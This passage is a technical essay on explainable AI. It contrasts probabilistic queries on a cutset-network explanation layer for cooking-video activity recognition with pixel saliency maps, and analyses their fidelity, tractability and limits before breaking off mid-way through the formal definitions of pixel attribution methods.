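# Explaining deep recognition systems by probabilistic queries and by pixel saliency maps: fidelity, usefulness and limits

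## Two kinds of explanation and what is asked of them

Explainable artificial intelligence is research into how to tell people why a machine-learning system gave the output it gave. Deep neural networks are the best-known example of systems that are hard to explain. A neural network classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers, passes them through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and produces a score for each thing it can recognise. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a large set of examples. The trained network may be very accurate, but a person who reads its weights learns almost nothing about why it recognised a carrot. Designers' responses to this problem include heat maps that mark the pixels that mattered to the network's output, and probability models that relate named things such as "cut" and "carrot" and can be used to answer questions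 about them.

### One frame, two outputs

A pixel attribution gives each pixel or region of an image a number for its contribution to one output of the network. For a frame of a cooking video in which a person cuts a carrot on a board, that output might be the score for "carrot". A saliency map shows the numbers as a heat map over the frame, with warm colours where the contribution is large. Ideally the warm patch lies on the carrot, but it may lie on the knife or the board. Some methods compute the numbers by tracing derivatives back to the pixels, while others cover parts of the image and record how the score changes. In either case, the user receives a picture with no words except the name of the output.

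The other kind of explanation consists of words and probabilities. *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos* (Roy, Nourani and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that users can ask questions such as "Did the person cut a carrot?" The system answers "Yes" and adds that the activity took place between 00:12 and 00:45 with a probability of 0.72. It also lists the most likely combinations of labels. A label is a variable with a human-readable name, such as an action, an object or a location, that the system classifies as present or absent. In a made-up example with only the labels "eat", "cut" and "carrot", the two most likely combinations for the first frame are "cut, carrot", with probability 0.87, and "eat, carrot", with 0.10. The example also gives a probability for each label on its own: 0.9 for "cut", 1.0 for "carrot" and 0.1 for "eat".

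All these figures come from a joint model, which assigns a probability to every combination of labels given the network's outputs. If *x* is those outputs and *y* specifies whether each label is present or absent, the model gives P(*y* | *x*), which sums to 1 over all possible *y*. The cooking system's 28 labels have more than 268 million combinations, far too many to learn one by one, so the system uses a compact joint model called a cutset network.

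A probabilistic query is a question that one answers by computing on the joint model. The marginal of a label is its probability after summing over all the others. In the frame above "carrot" occurs in both leading combinations, so its marginal is at least 0.87 + 0.10 = 0.97, which the example rounds to 1.0. A query may also take some labels as given: the probability of "cut" given "carrot" is the probability of both together divided by that of "carrot", or about 0.9. The most probable assignment, MAP for short, is the single most likely combination of values for all the labels that the evidence leaves open. Here it is "cut, carrot". (XAITK's *Learning Tractable Interpretable Cutset Networks*, the documentation of a software library for such models, uses the name "most probable explanation".)

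Marginals and MAP can lead a reader to different conclusions even when both are computed correctly from the same model. Suppose a model gives 0.40 to "cut, carrot", 0.30 to "peel, carrot" and 0.30 to "peel, orange". The MAP is "cut, carrot", but the marginal of "peel" is 0.60 and that of "cut" is 0.40. Someone who sees only the marginals will think the person is peeling, while someone who sees only the MAP will think the person is cutting.

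### Fidelity, and what it is not

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation represents the model it explains. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, prefer the word "faithfulness" for how accurately an interpretation represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, use "veracity" for much the same thing. All three terms describe a relation between an explanation and a model, so calling an explanation highly faithful is incomplete without saying which model it is faithful to.

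In the made-up cooking example, a saliency map and an answer from the joint model could both have full fidelity, but to different models. In the second frame, the neural network's output contains "cut" but not "carrot". The joint model, which treats the network as a noisy sensor, still gives "cut, carrot" a probability of 0.75, and that becomes the system's decision. A perfect saliency map for the network's "carrot" score would explain why the network missed a carrot that the system then reported. A perfect answer from the joint model would explain the report but not how the network got from pixels to its outputs.

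Researchers also differ in how much they demand of an explanation. When the explanation is itself a model that can make decisions, such as a decision tree that imitates a network, some researchers measure fidelity by how often the two models make the same decision. But two models can make the same decisions for different reasons. If carrots and cutting boards always appear together in the videos, a tree that tests for a cutting board will match a network that responds to the carrot itself. Inferring matching reasons from matching decisions requires the assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the work on the subject relies on this assumption.

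Accuracy, by contrast, concerns whether the system's answers are correct. If a system mistakes an orange for a carrot, an explanation that correctly describes how it did so has full fidelity, even though the model is wrong. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts Camburu's definition, under which a faithful explanation describes the model's decision process, whether or not it contains the right argument for the task. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise reject tests of faithfulness that rely on correct answers supplied by humans, because such tests favour explanations of what the model should have done.

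Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. A text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce what a person might say, with no guarantee that this reflects the classifier's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives such an explanation with a prediction of reoffending, and they think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A heat map that closely covers the carrot carries a similar danger. It looks right because the viewer knows where the carrot is, which is not evidence about the network. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) accordingly treats plausibility as independent of both the correctness of the model and the faithfulness of the interpretation. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024), a comparison of explanation methods on text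 tasks, suggests that a method could be both faithful and plausible, although it measured plausibility against explanations by the language model GPT-4, which are a weak substitute for human judgement.

Usefulness is how much an explanation measurably helps a person in a task, by reducing errors, saving time or improving their predictions of what the system will do. An explanation can be useful without fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a case in which the explanation of a text classifier highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they rely on the classifier when it is right and do better at their task, although the highlighting is unrelated to how the classifier decided.

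An explanation that is faithful but not useful is just as easy to construct. A printout of every parameter in a cutset network would be perfectly faithful to the network but would not help a cook. *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos* (Roy, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2019), an earlier workshop paper with the same main title, calls the probabilistic layer interpretable because its structure and parameters can be explained to "an expert user" through graph theory and probability theory. Ordinary users see only the layer's answers. Nourani and colleagues make the general point that an explanation can be truthful without being meaningful to the user, or the reverse, though truthfulness sometimes affects how meaningful people find it.

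### Two distinctions inside one contrast

Probabilistic queries and saliency maps differ in two ways. An explanation may come from a computation on the model that made the decision, or it may be post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces it after the model has decided. In either case, its vocabulary may be labels or pixels. The Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme of DARPA, the research agency of the United States Department of Defense, included all four combinations.

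The cooking system explains its decisions in labels, which it computes by querying the same joint model that made the decisions. Roy and colleagues at one point call these explanations "post-hoc" although they come from the deciding model, presumably because users see them as an addition to an answer. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is post hoc and works in pixels. It leaves a trained network unchanged and derives a heat map from the network's internal signals. Gunning (2017), the programme's manager, lists Grad-CAM in the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* among the techniques of a team under the contractor Raytheon BBN.

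Another contractor, Charles River Analytics, produces post-hoc explanations in labels. According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), its method probes a trained network for concepts that a user has defined, systematically includes or removes those concepts, and builds a causal probabilistic model of their effect on the network's operation. The user receives a narrative from that second model. This method also answers from a probability model over named concepts, but the model approximates a network that makes its decisions without it.

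Attention mechanisms, which Gunning lists for the team at SRI International, supply the remaining combination. A network with visual attention computes a weight for each region of the image that determines how much the region contributes to its answer, so a heat map of the weights shows part of the computation behind that answer. Even this does not guarantee fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers had considered attention inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on it, and they conclude that claims of inherent interpretability need the same tests as any post-hoc method. This applies equally to a cutset network. In the simpler case of a linear classifier on raw pixels, the attribution is exact because the score is a sum of one term per pixel.

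Comparing the cooking system with Grad-CAM therefore could not, by itself, show why one did better. The advantage might come from the explanation's vocabulary or from its source, and only a comparison that holds one of these fixed could separate their effects.

### The claim and where it came from

DARPA started its programme in May 2017 with eleven teams of developers. According to Gunning and Aha, the programme aimed to let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, and its premise was that the methods that predict best are often the hardest to explain. Its three strategies were to modify deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, to learn models with an interpretable structure, and to infer an approximate explainable model from a black box by experiment. Gunning's slides describe the University of Texas at Dallas project, led by Vibhav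 Gogate, as work on interpretable models outside deep learning, using videos of cooking and of biology experiments. The team went on to build a hybrid system that relies on a deep network for accuracy and on a joint model on top of it for explanations.

Roy and colleagues claim that this design's explanations have high fidelity because they come directly from the joint model. They also claim that users can build a mental model of the system (a set of beliefs about how it works and when it fails) by posing many queries, and that such queries yield insights that are "either absent or very difficult to extract from pixel-level explanations". Their example is a user who notices that the system predicts an orange accurately only when a knife and a cutting board are in the frame.

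The example is somewhat convincing because it concerns a dependence among several named things across many frames, whereas a saliency map gives one number per pixel for one output on one image. A viewer might still guess at the dependence if many maps for "orange" highlighted the knife, so "very difficult" would be a safer description than "absent". Roy and colleagues argue for the comparison but report no experiment comparing their explanations with heat maps. The control group in their test of explanations saw no explanations.

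They write that the framework is not meant to provide low-level pixel explanations of the deep network. Its purpose is to make the system explainable "as a whole" through label probabilities, and they hypothesize that this will give users a good understanding of the system's strengths and weaknesses. It would therefore be unfair to fault them for not explaining the network's inner workings. However, the joint model has access to the network only through its outputs, which may limit how far the system can be explained "as a whole".

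In a later article, *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos using Deep Learning and Tractable Probabilistic Models*, Roy, Nourani and colleagues (2023) restate the group's case with more emphasis on the rival approach. They object that existing technology explains a network through a second model without any guarantee of how closely it mimics the network, and they describe their own explanations as "faithful to the model". They add that a single joint model can answer many kinds of question, because a new type of explanation requires changing only the reasoning algorithm, while other approaches would have to train a separate model for each type. This flexibility would be an advantage even if the labels were poor descriptions of what the network detects.

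### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof can settle a question of fidelity for every input at once. If an algorithm computes marginals exactly, then the displayed probability is the joint model's own marginal, which needs no confirmation from tests on videos. The proof covers only the model in the theorem, so it does not show whether the probability is right about the actual kitchen, or whether a user who sees three combinations out of millions draws the right conclusion from them. Refuting fidelity is easier, since a single counterexample defeats a universal claim. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it too easy, because an explanation that approximates a model must lose information and will therefore deviate from the model somewhere. They call for measures of how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs.

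Computational tests can supply such degrees. A heat map is meant to show which parts of the input mattered. One can check it by erasing the highest-scoring parts and seeing whether the decision changes, or by erasing the lowest-scoring parts and seeing whether it stays the same. A test on annotated videos can measure whether a joint model corrects the network's errors, though this tests accuracy. The results hold for the models and data tested and may not carry over to others.

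Only experiments with people can measure usefulness. In DARPA's evaluation plan, described by Gunning and Aha, users performed a task with explanations, without them, with partial ones, and with a conventional system that offers none. The measures were user satisfaction, the quality of the user's mental model, task performance, appropriate trust and, as an extra, the ability to correct the system. None of these compares an explanation directly with the model it describes. Jacovi and Goldberg even say that users' performance is unrelated to faithfulness, because performance will improve whenever plausible explanations correlate with correct answers. A more precise test is to have people predict the system's output on new cases, which shows whether they have learned how it behaves. They may still predict well just from having seen the system's answers, so the experiment needs a group that saw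 the answers without explanations.

A case report describes how one or a few developers used an explanation to look for a fault. It can establish that they found a particular fault this way, and it often gives more detail than an experiment would about how they found it. Learning how often the same search fails, or whether a different tool would have led to the fault sooner, requires more cases and a comparison.

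## Formal analysis of explanations drawn from a joint probability model

A proof that the cooking system's explanations are faithful would have to cover every step between the video frame and the words on the screen. A neural network first turns each frame into a set of labels. A joint model, which Roy and colleagues call the explanation layer, then revises the labels, makes the decision and answers the user's questions.

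### From a frame to a decision

The network is GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier pre-trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. It originally divides a probability of 1 among roughly 1,000 categories, so a higher score for one category means lower scores for the rest. That does not suit a video frame that contains an action, an object and a location at once. Roy and colleagues therefore replaced the last stage with 28 separate outputs and trained the modified network further on cooking videos. The outputs stand for 12 actions, 7 objects, 8 locations and a label for "none". Each output is 1 if the network classifies its label as present and 0 otherwise.

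The explanation layer receives only these 28 ones and zeros. Roy and colleagues (2023) describe it as a conditional cutset network that models P(*y* | *x*), the probability of the true labels given these outputs. Each training example pairs the recognition network's outputs for one frame with human annotators' labels, so the layer can learn which labels go together and which ones the recognition network tends to miss. If that network outputs "cut" and "cutting board" but no object, and most training frames with those outputs showed a carrot, the layer will give "carrot" a high probability. The system's decision for the frame is the layer's most probable assignment (MAP), which is more accurate than the recognition network's raw outputs on most of the group's measures.

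### A cutset network with two labels

Rahman, Kothalkar and Gogate, in *Cutset Networks*, define the model as a tree of conditioning choices with a small Bayesian network at the end of each path. Every node of the upper tree stands for one label. The branches below it fix the label's value, and each branch carries the probability of that value given the choices above it. After a few choices the branching stops, and a Bayesian network, in which arrows show which labels depend directly on which, covers the labels that remain. This network is tree-shaped, so each label in it depends directly on at most one other. The probability of a full combination of labels is

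P(*y*) = (product of the branch probabilities on the path that *y* follows) × (probability of the remaining labels in the network at the end of that path).

This structure needs far less space than a full table of the combinations. A cutset network for the 28 labels that branches on three of them along every path has 7 branching nodes and 8 leaves, and each leaf covers 25 labels with 49 numbers (one for the label at the top of its tree and two for each of the others). The total is 399 probabilities. However, such a model can represent only joint distributions in which the labels form a simple tree once a few of them are known.

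The conditional version replaces each of these probabilities with a small classifier that takes the network's outputs as input. With logistic regression, for example, a branch probability is σ(*w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₂₈*x*₂₈), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and the weights *w* are learned in training. Given the 28 outputs for a frame, each classifier produces a probability, and the result is an ordinary cutset network for that frame.

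In a constructed example, the action in one frame is either "cut" or "eat" and the object is either a carrot or an orange. The middle column lists the probability the layer gives each of the four pairs.

| Pair | Joint model | Labels treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| cut, carrot | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| cut, orange | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| eat, carrot | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| eat, orange | 0.00 | 0.12 |

As in the peeling example, the MAP and the marginals point to different actions. The MAP pair is "eat, carrot", but the marginal of "cut" is 0.60. The marginal of "carrot" is 0.70. The right-hand column shows the result of multiplying the marginals as if the labels were independent. The most probable pair becomes "cut, carrot" at 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, although the joint model gives that pair only 0.30. Multiplication also gives 0.12 to eating an orange, which the joint model rules out. GoogLeNet's 28 separate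 outputs have the same problem, since they contain no information about how the labels combine. Roy and colleagues write that such inferences are impossible on the network alone unless one treats the labels as independent.

Drawn as a cutset network that branches on the action, the example looks like this:

```
action
├── cut (0.60) ── object: carrot 0.50, orange 0.50
└── eat (0.40) ── object: carrot 1.00, orange 0.00
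```

Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the joint probability in the table, such as 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 for "cut, carrot". The probability of a carrot given that the person is cutting is 0.50, as shown on the upper branch, which matches the definition, 0.30 / 0.60. If the action is unknown, the probability of a carrot is 0.70, so in this model cutting is evidence against the carrot and for the orange. A user who asked only about single labels would not learn this.

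### Which questions are cheap

For joint models in general, even simple questions are expensive. According to Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, computing a marginal is #P-hard and finding the MAP is NP-hard. In practice this means that nobody knows an algorithm for either task that avoids exponentially growing running times in the worst case. Cutset networks avoid the problem because they belong to a class of models called probabilistic circuits, which consist of nested sums and products. The example can be written as

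0.6 × [cut] × (0.5 × [carrot] + 0.5 × [orange]) + 0.4 × [eat] × (1 × [carrot] + 0 × [orange]),

where each bracketed word is a switch. To compute a marginal, one sets a switch to 0 if its value contradicts the question and to 1 otherwise. For the probability of a carrot, [orange] is 0 and the other switches are 1, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. A single pass through the formula is enough, however many combinations it stands for.

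The MAP can be found with the same formula by setting every switch to 1 and replacing each sum with a maximum. The inner brackets become 0.5 and 1, the outer comparison is between 0.30 and 0.40, and tracing the larger value back gives "eat, carrot". This replacement is valid because the model is deterministic in Leland and Choi's sense, meaning that for any complete combination of labels, at most one term of each sum is above zero. A person in this example is either cutting or eating, so the two halves of the outer sum are never both above zero for the same combination. Rahman and colleagues prove that computing either marginals or the full MAP takes time proportional to the number of labels times the number of nodes, or roughly the size of the network.

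Determinism is easy to lose, because many of the most accurate circuits contain hidden variables, which do not correspond to any label. In an average of several cutset networks, for example, the hidden variable is the choice of network. *Look Ma, No Latent Variables*, a paper on learning better cutset networks, notes in its abstract that models with latent variables keep fast marginals but lose fast MAP. It also reports that cutset networks learned by existing techniques are much less accurate than models with latent variables. In *Cutset Bayesian Networks*, Rahman, Jin and Gogate describe a similar trade-off, in which tractable models generalise worse than intractable ones but often give better estimates at prediction time, when inference in the intractable ones is unreliable. A developer who chooses a cutset network may therefore get exact answers from a cruder model of the kitchen, though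 the answers are no less faithful to that model.

Some questions stay hard even on a cutset network. One is marginal MAP, which finds the most likely values of some labels after summing over the rest, as in "What is the person most likely doing, whatever the object?" Arya, Rahman and Gogate (2024) note in *Neural Network Approximators for Marginal MAP in Probabilistic Circuits* that marginal MAP is NP-hard on cutset networks, although full MAP takes linear time.

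The example shows where the difficulty comes from if one redraws the tree with the object at the top:

0.7 × [carrot] × (3/7 × [cut] + 4/7 × [eat]) + 0.3 × [orange] × (1 × [cut] + 0 × [eat]).

The task now is to choose an action after summing over the objects. Because the actions lie inside that sum, the correct method is to fix one action at a time, compute its marginal and compare the results, which are 0.60 and 0.40. Taking the larger value in each inner bracket and then adding gives 0.7 × 4/7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.70, which is not the probability of either action because it combines "eat" for the carrot with "cut" for the orange. Comparing marginals is easy with two candidates, but 20 yes-or-no labels have more than a million joint values. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) explains why the problem is hard in general: the maximisation step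 needs a deterministic circuit, summing out variables can destroy determinism, and ensuring that it survives is itself NP-hard.

A popular shortcut is to find the full MAP and discard the labels that are not of interest. Arya and colleagues report that its answers are often far from optimal. In the example, the full MAP is "eat, carrot", so dropping the object gives "eat", with a probability of 0.40, instead of the more probable "cut", with 0.60.

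The hardness result is less serious for the cooking system because its vocabulary allows only 12 × 8 × 9 = 864 triples of action, object and location, counting "none" as a possible object or location. In the single-frame model, 864 linear passes could compute the marginal of every triple, which would allow an exact ranking. The difficulty would return with a vocabulary of thousands of labels or with questions about many labels at once.

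### Linking the frames

A conditional cutset network handles each frame separately, yet a carrot on the board in one frame is almost certainly there in the next. The full system therefore uses a dynamic version, in which the labels of a frame also depend on those of the frame before. For a video of *n* frames, Roy and colleagues define

P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*y*₁ | *x*₁) × P(*y*₂ | *x*₂, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*ₙ, *y*ₙ₋₁),

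where *x*ₜ is the network's outputs for frame *t* and *y*ₜ is the true labels. The formula rests on two simplifying assumptions. Given the previous frame and the current outputs, earlier frames carry no further information about the current labels, and the same rule governs every step after the first. Each factor is a conditional cutset network. Training takes the true labels of the previous frame as an extra input, whereas at run time the system has to work with estimates of them.

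Linking the frames removes the guarantee of exact answers. Computing the exact marginal of "carrot" in frame 2 would require summing over every combination of labels in frame 1, weighted by its probability, and each combination may lead to a different cutset network for frame 2. Roy, Rahman and colleagues say in the abstract of *Dynamic Cutset Networks* (2021) that exact inference is intractable when the conditional cutset networks are arbitrary.

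The system instead uses a sampling method called particle filtering. It draws a combination of labels for frame 1 from P(*y*₁ | *x*₁), then a combination for frame 2 given the one just drawn, and so on to the end of the video. Each sequence is a particle, and the group used 100 of them. To estimate the label probabilities in a frame, the system computes exact marginals on each of the 100 cutset networks that the particles produce for that frame, then averages them.

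With the formula above, each particle in this procedure is an exact random draw from the model, because every step samples directly from the corresponding factor in the formula. Roy and colleagues introduce the procedure as a way to approximate a posterior distribution that is NP-hard to compute, but the approximation comes from estimating a probability or a maximum from only 100 draws. Summing over the labels of later frames removes their factors from the formula, so later outputs cannot change the probabilities for an earlier frame. If the network misses a carrot at first and detects it clearly a second later, the model cannot correct the earlier frame.

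A marginal estimated by averaging over 100 independent particles has a standard error of at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100), where *p* is the label's probability, and this never exceeds 0.05. A score of 0.72 in a single frame would have a standard error of up to 0.045. A user therefore cannot distinguish a gap between 0.72 and 0.70 from sampling error, but can rely on the difference between 0.9 and 0.1.

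The MAP estimate is more vulnerable to sampling error. The average of 100 cutset networks is a mixture with a hidden variable, so it lacks the determinism that makes MAP inference fast in a single network. The system instead takes the most probable combination among its samples, which Roy and colleagues call equivalent to MAP inference. The two are equivalent only if the true MAP is among the samples. If the most probable combination has a probability of 0.87, 100 samples will almost certainly include it. If it has a probability of 0.01, in a frame where the model spreads its probability over very many combinations, 100 samples will miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The errors therefore concentrate in frames where the model is uncertain, which is where users most need a reliable explanation.

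Constraining a model's structure can make exact inference possible. The AND/OR conditional cutset networks in *Dynamic Cutset Networks*, for example, allow it in linear time under certain conditions. The 2023 article mentions constraints of this kind as future work for the cooking system.

### What reaches the user

The system does most of its computing before anyone asks a question. When a new video arrives, it runs every frame through GoogLeNet and the dynamic model, finds the most likely activities in each frame, and joins consecutive frames with the same top activity into a segment. It then averages the label probabilities over each segment and stores the results in a database. The user receives three things from this database.

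| What the user receives | How the system computes it |
|---|---|
| Video segments | Runs of frames whose most probable triple matches the question |
| Ranked triples | The combinations with the highest likelihood, averaged over the segment |
| Label scores | The marginal of each action, object and location, averaged over the segment |

A question is a triple of action, object and location, and the user may leave parts of it open. "Does the person cut anything?" fixes the action and accepts any object and location. The system answers "Yes" if the stored top triple of at least one segment matches and "No" otherwise. After a "No", it looks for segments that match in two of the three parts, or in one if it finds none. A user who asks whether the person takes a knife from the drawer may therefore get a segment in which the person takes a peeler instead.

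No theorem about cutset networks covers the processing that these rules add. In a segment with the probabilities of the constructed example, the top pair is "eat, carrot", so the system finds no match for the question "Does the person cut anything?" and answers "No". Yet the joint model gives "cut" a probability of 0.60, which the label scores beside the answer would show. The matching rule has the same effect as the shortcut that Arya and colleagues criticise, because it takes the full MAP and discards the labels that the question left open. The shortcut is unnecessary here because the probability of "cut" is a plain marginal.

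The 2021 article describes another rule, by which the system displays segments where the marginal probability of the queried activity exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of one half, the same segment would count as a match. The two rules can give different results when several combinations compete, but they agree when one combination dominates, which may well be the usual case in short, simple cooking scenes.

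Averaging over a segment loses information too. A score of 0.2 for "orange" may mean a probability of 0.2 in every frame, or 0.4 in half the frames and 0 in the rest. The score is correct as an average, but a user would be mistaken to read it as the probability at a particular moment in the segment.

### How much "faithful by construction" guarantees

The 2021 article relies on the explanations coming from the same model that makes the decision. It also relies on cutset networks being tractable, which it takes to ensure that the explanations can be computed accurately and efficiently. The claim about computation is correct for the single-frame layer, because the algorithms for marginals and MAP are exact.

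The word "accurately" needs qualification for the full system, because the same article reports using exact inference for the single-frame layer but approximate inference with 100 particles for the dynamic one. The 2023 article says in its discussion of future work that computing marginals and computing MAP are both NP-hard in the dynamic model. It still describes the explanations as "optimal or close to optimal", but gives no error bound. The bound above suggests that this description is fair for label scores and for confident frames, but it remains unproven for the ranking of triples in uncertain frames.

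The explanation and the decision come from the same 100 particles, so the explanation is in one sense faithful to the decision, even where both depart from the ideal model. If the system reports "cut, carrot" because that was the best combination it had drawn, showing that combination reveals exactly what the system used. But the user will interpret the scores as the model's probabilities and expect a second run to produce the same ones. A second run with different random draws could rank close alternatives differently, even though the video and the model were the same.

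### Where fidelity stops

A more basic limit follows from the architecture and does not depend on sampling. In the single-frame model, if GoogLeNet gives the same 28 outputs for two frames, every classifier in the conditional cutset network receives the same input and returns the same probability. The two frames therefore produce the same cutset network, and every query has the same answer on both, so the decision, the ranked triples and the scores are identical. This holds even if one frame shows a carrot in good light and the other shows an orange towel that GoogLeNet misclassified as a carrot.

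Converting the outputs to ones and zeros tightens this limit. Suppose the network counts a label as present when its internal score exceeds one half. A carrot with a score of 0.51 and one with a score of 0.99 both become a 1, so the layer cannot report how confident the network was about a particular frame. It instead supplies the average reliability of the output "carrot" in training frames with similar outputs. Using the raw scores would remove this problem, but frames with equal scores would still receive the same explanation.

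In the dynamic model, the argument applies to the history of outputs, so two frames with the same current outputs may receive different answers if different outputs preceded them. If two videos have the same outputs in every frame, they have the same distribution over labels, and their explanations can differ only because of the random draws.

The same argument applies to whole networks. Suppose two networks give identical outputs on every frame of the training and test videos, but one responds to the shape of the carrot and the other to the cutting board that always lies beneath it. Training an explanation layer on either network's outputs is the same computation, so both systems get the same layer and the same explanations, and no query about these videos can tell the networks apart. On a new video of a carrot in a bowl, the network that responds to the cutting board would fail and the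 other would not, but no one could have predicted this from the explanations for the earlier videos.

Roy and colleagues illustrate the advantage of label explanations with a user who notices that the system predicts an orange accurately only when a knife and a cutting board are in the frame. This dependence could arise in two places. The layer may have learned that oranges, knives and boards go together, and so give "orange" a low probability whenever the other labels are absent. Or the network may output "orange" only when the pixels of the board are present. A query can detect the dependence in the layer by holding the network's outputs fixed and comparing the probability of "orange" given a board with its probability given no board. A query can't detect the dependence in the network, because the layer doesn't contain it. The user would notice it only as a pattern across many videos, and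 would have to watch them, because accuracy depends on what was really on the counter.

Such a regularity is enough for some purposes. A person deciding when to check the system's answers can use the rule "do not trust it about oranges without a board" without knowing where the fault lies. A developer who wants to repair the fault does need to know, because retraining the layer will not help if the fault is in the network. To find out, the developer has to analyse the path from pixels to outputs, either with a saliency map or with probabilistic queries about the pixels themselves.

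### Does a MAP answer explain the decision?

Within the layer, the MAP explains the network's outputs but does little to explain the system's report. Its alternative name, "most probable explanation", comes from diagnosis, where the MAP explains the evidence, as a disease explains a set of symptoms. In the cooking system, a person cutting a carrot explains why the network produced the outputs it did. A user who asks why the system reported "cut, carrot" wants an explanation of the report. Since the report is the MAP, presenting the MAP as its explanation only tells the user that the system chose this combination because it was the most probable.

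In *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*, Kwisthout (2022) calls this kind of justification trivial. He argues that the computation is a black box for the user because summing over the unobserved variables hides which of them mattered. This objection applies more to the first entry in the cooking system's list of ranked triples than to the others. If the second entry is "cut, orange", the user learns which alternative the system came close to choosing, and if oranges often rank second behind carrots, that may suggest the system confuses the two. The segment also gives the user something to check by watching. However, none of these items gives a reason for the decision, because they describe it and its competitors but not what would have changed the outcome.

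In Kwisthout's proposal, a MAP answer is MAP-independent of an unobserved variable if the answer would stay the same whatever the variable's value. Otherwise the answer depends on the variable, and an explanation should mention the variable. In Kwisthout's example, a machine part is normal with probability 0.6 and faulty with probability 0.4. The hypothesis *a* has a probability of 0.6 if the part is normal and 0.3 if it is faulty. When the part's state is unknown, the probability of *a* is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48, so the best answer is "not *a*". If an inspection confirms that the part is normal, the probability of *a* rises to 0.6 and the best answer becomes *a*. The original answer is therefore "not *a*" largely because nobody has inspected the part.

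The carrot example behaves in the same way when the user asks only about the action. With the object unknown, the answer is "cut", at 0.60. Learning that the object is an orange makes "cut" certain, but learning that it is a carrot lowers the probability of "cut" to 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43, and changes the answer to "eat". Kwisthout connects his concept with an earlier measure, the same-decision probability of Choi and colleagues, which is the probability that the decision would stay the same if the unknown variables became known. Here it is 0.30, the probability of an orange, so the system would answer "cut" with a confidence of 0.60 although there is a 70 per cent chance that learning the object would change the answer. Neither the MAP nor the label scores contain this information, and "cut, unless the object is a carrot" is more informative than "cut, 0.60".

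Unobserved variables can also change the answer jointly even when none of them would change it alone. In another of Kwisthout's examples, *a* has a probability of 0.42 or 0.26 depending on one variable, and of 0.44 or 0.30 depending on another. All four probabilities are below one half, so the answer is "not *a*" whichever single variable becomes known. When both variables take their first value, however, the probability of *a* is 0.6 and the answer changes to *a*. Kwisthout calls such an answer weakly MAP-independent and reserves "strongly MAP-independent" for answers that no combination of values can change.

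The simple algorithm for checking strong independence tries every combination of values for the variables in question, so its running time doubles with each added yes-or-no variable. Kwisthout proves that a decision version of the problem is complete for a complexity class thought to lie well beyond NP. For one variable, or a small set, the check is feasible whenever MAP is. Checking a single label on the single-frame cutset network would take two MAP computations, one with the label present and one with it absent.

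The method needs adapting for the cooking system, where the full MAP assigns a value to every label and leaves none unobserved. It applies directly to questions about a subset of the labels, such as the one about the action. In the dynamic model, it could also apply to the labels of the previous frame, which the system never observes. If the answer "carrot" would change once the previous frame was known to contain no carrot, the decision depends on persistence, and the user could be told that the current frame contributed little.

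One could also test the evidence by switching off the network's output "cutting board", recomputing the MAP and seeing whether "carrot" remains. Doing this for all 28 outputs in the single-frame layer takes 28 linear computations. The result would be a reason in the ordinary sense, such as that the system reported a carrot because the network had detected a board. Kwisthout leaves the relevance of observed variables to future work. He also says that justifications based on MAP-independence should be tested in a real decision-support system to see whether they help people understand its advice.

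## Formal analysis of pixel attributions

A developer can test the cooking system's decision by switching off one of the network's outputs and recomputing. Occlusion is a similar test applied one stage earlier, to the network's input. The developer covers part of the frame, runs the network again and records how far the score for "carrot" falls. Occlusion is the simplest of several methods that assign numbers to pixels. Each method has an exact definition, and two methods can correctly assign different numbers to the same pixel.

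### Five definitions

Let *f*(*x*) be the network's score for one label on a frame *x* with pixel values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. Several methods also need a baseline *b*, an image that stands for the absence of information and is often all black.

The input gradient is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel:

*g*ⱼ = ∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*x*ⱼ.

It answers how fast the score would change if pixel *j* became very slightly brighter and every other pixel stayed the same.

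Occlusion replaces a whole patch *S* with the baseline and measures the drop:

*o*(*S*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with the pixels in *S* taken from *b*).

It answers how much of the score would disappear if someone covered this patch and nothing else.

Integrated gradients follow a gradual fade from the baseline to the frame. The method averages the gradient of each pixel over the fade and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

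IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ⱼ d*t*.

The result is each pixel's share of the rise in the score during the fade.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Let *v*(*S*) be the average score when only the pixels in *S* are visible. The Shapley value of pixel *j* is

φⱼ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)],

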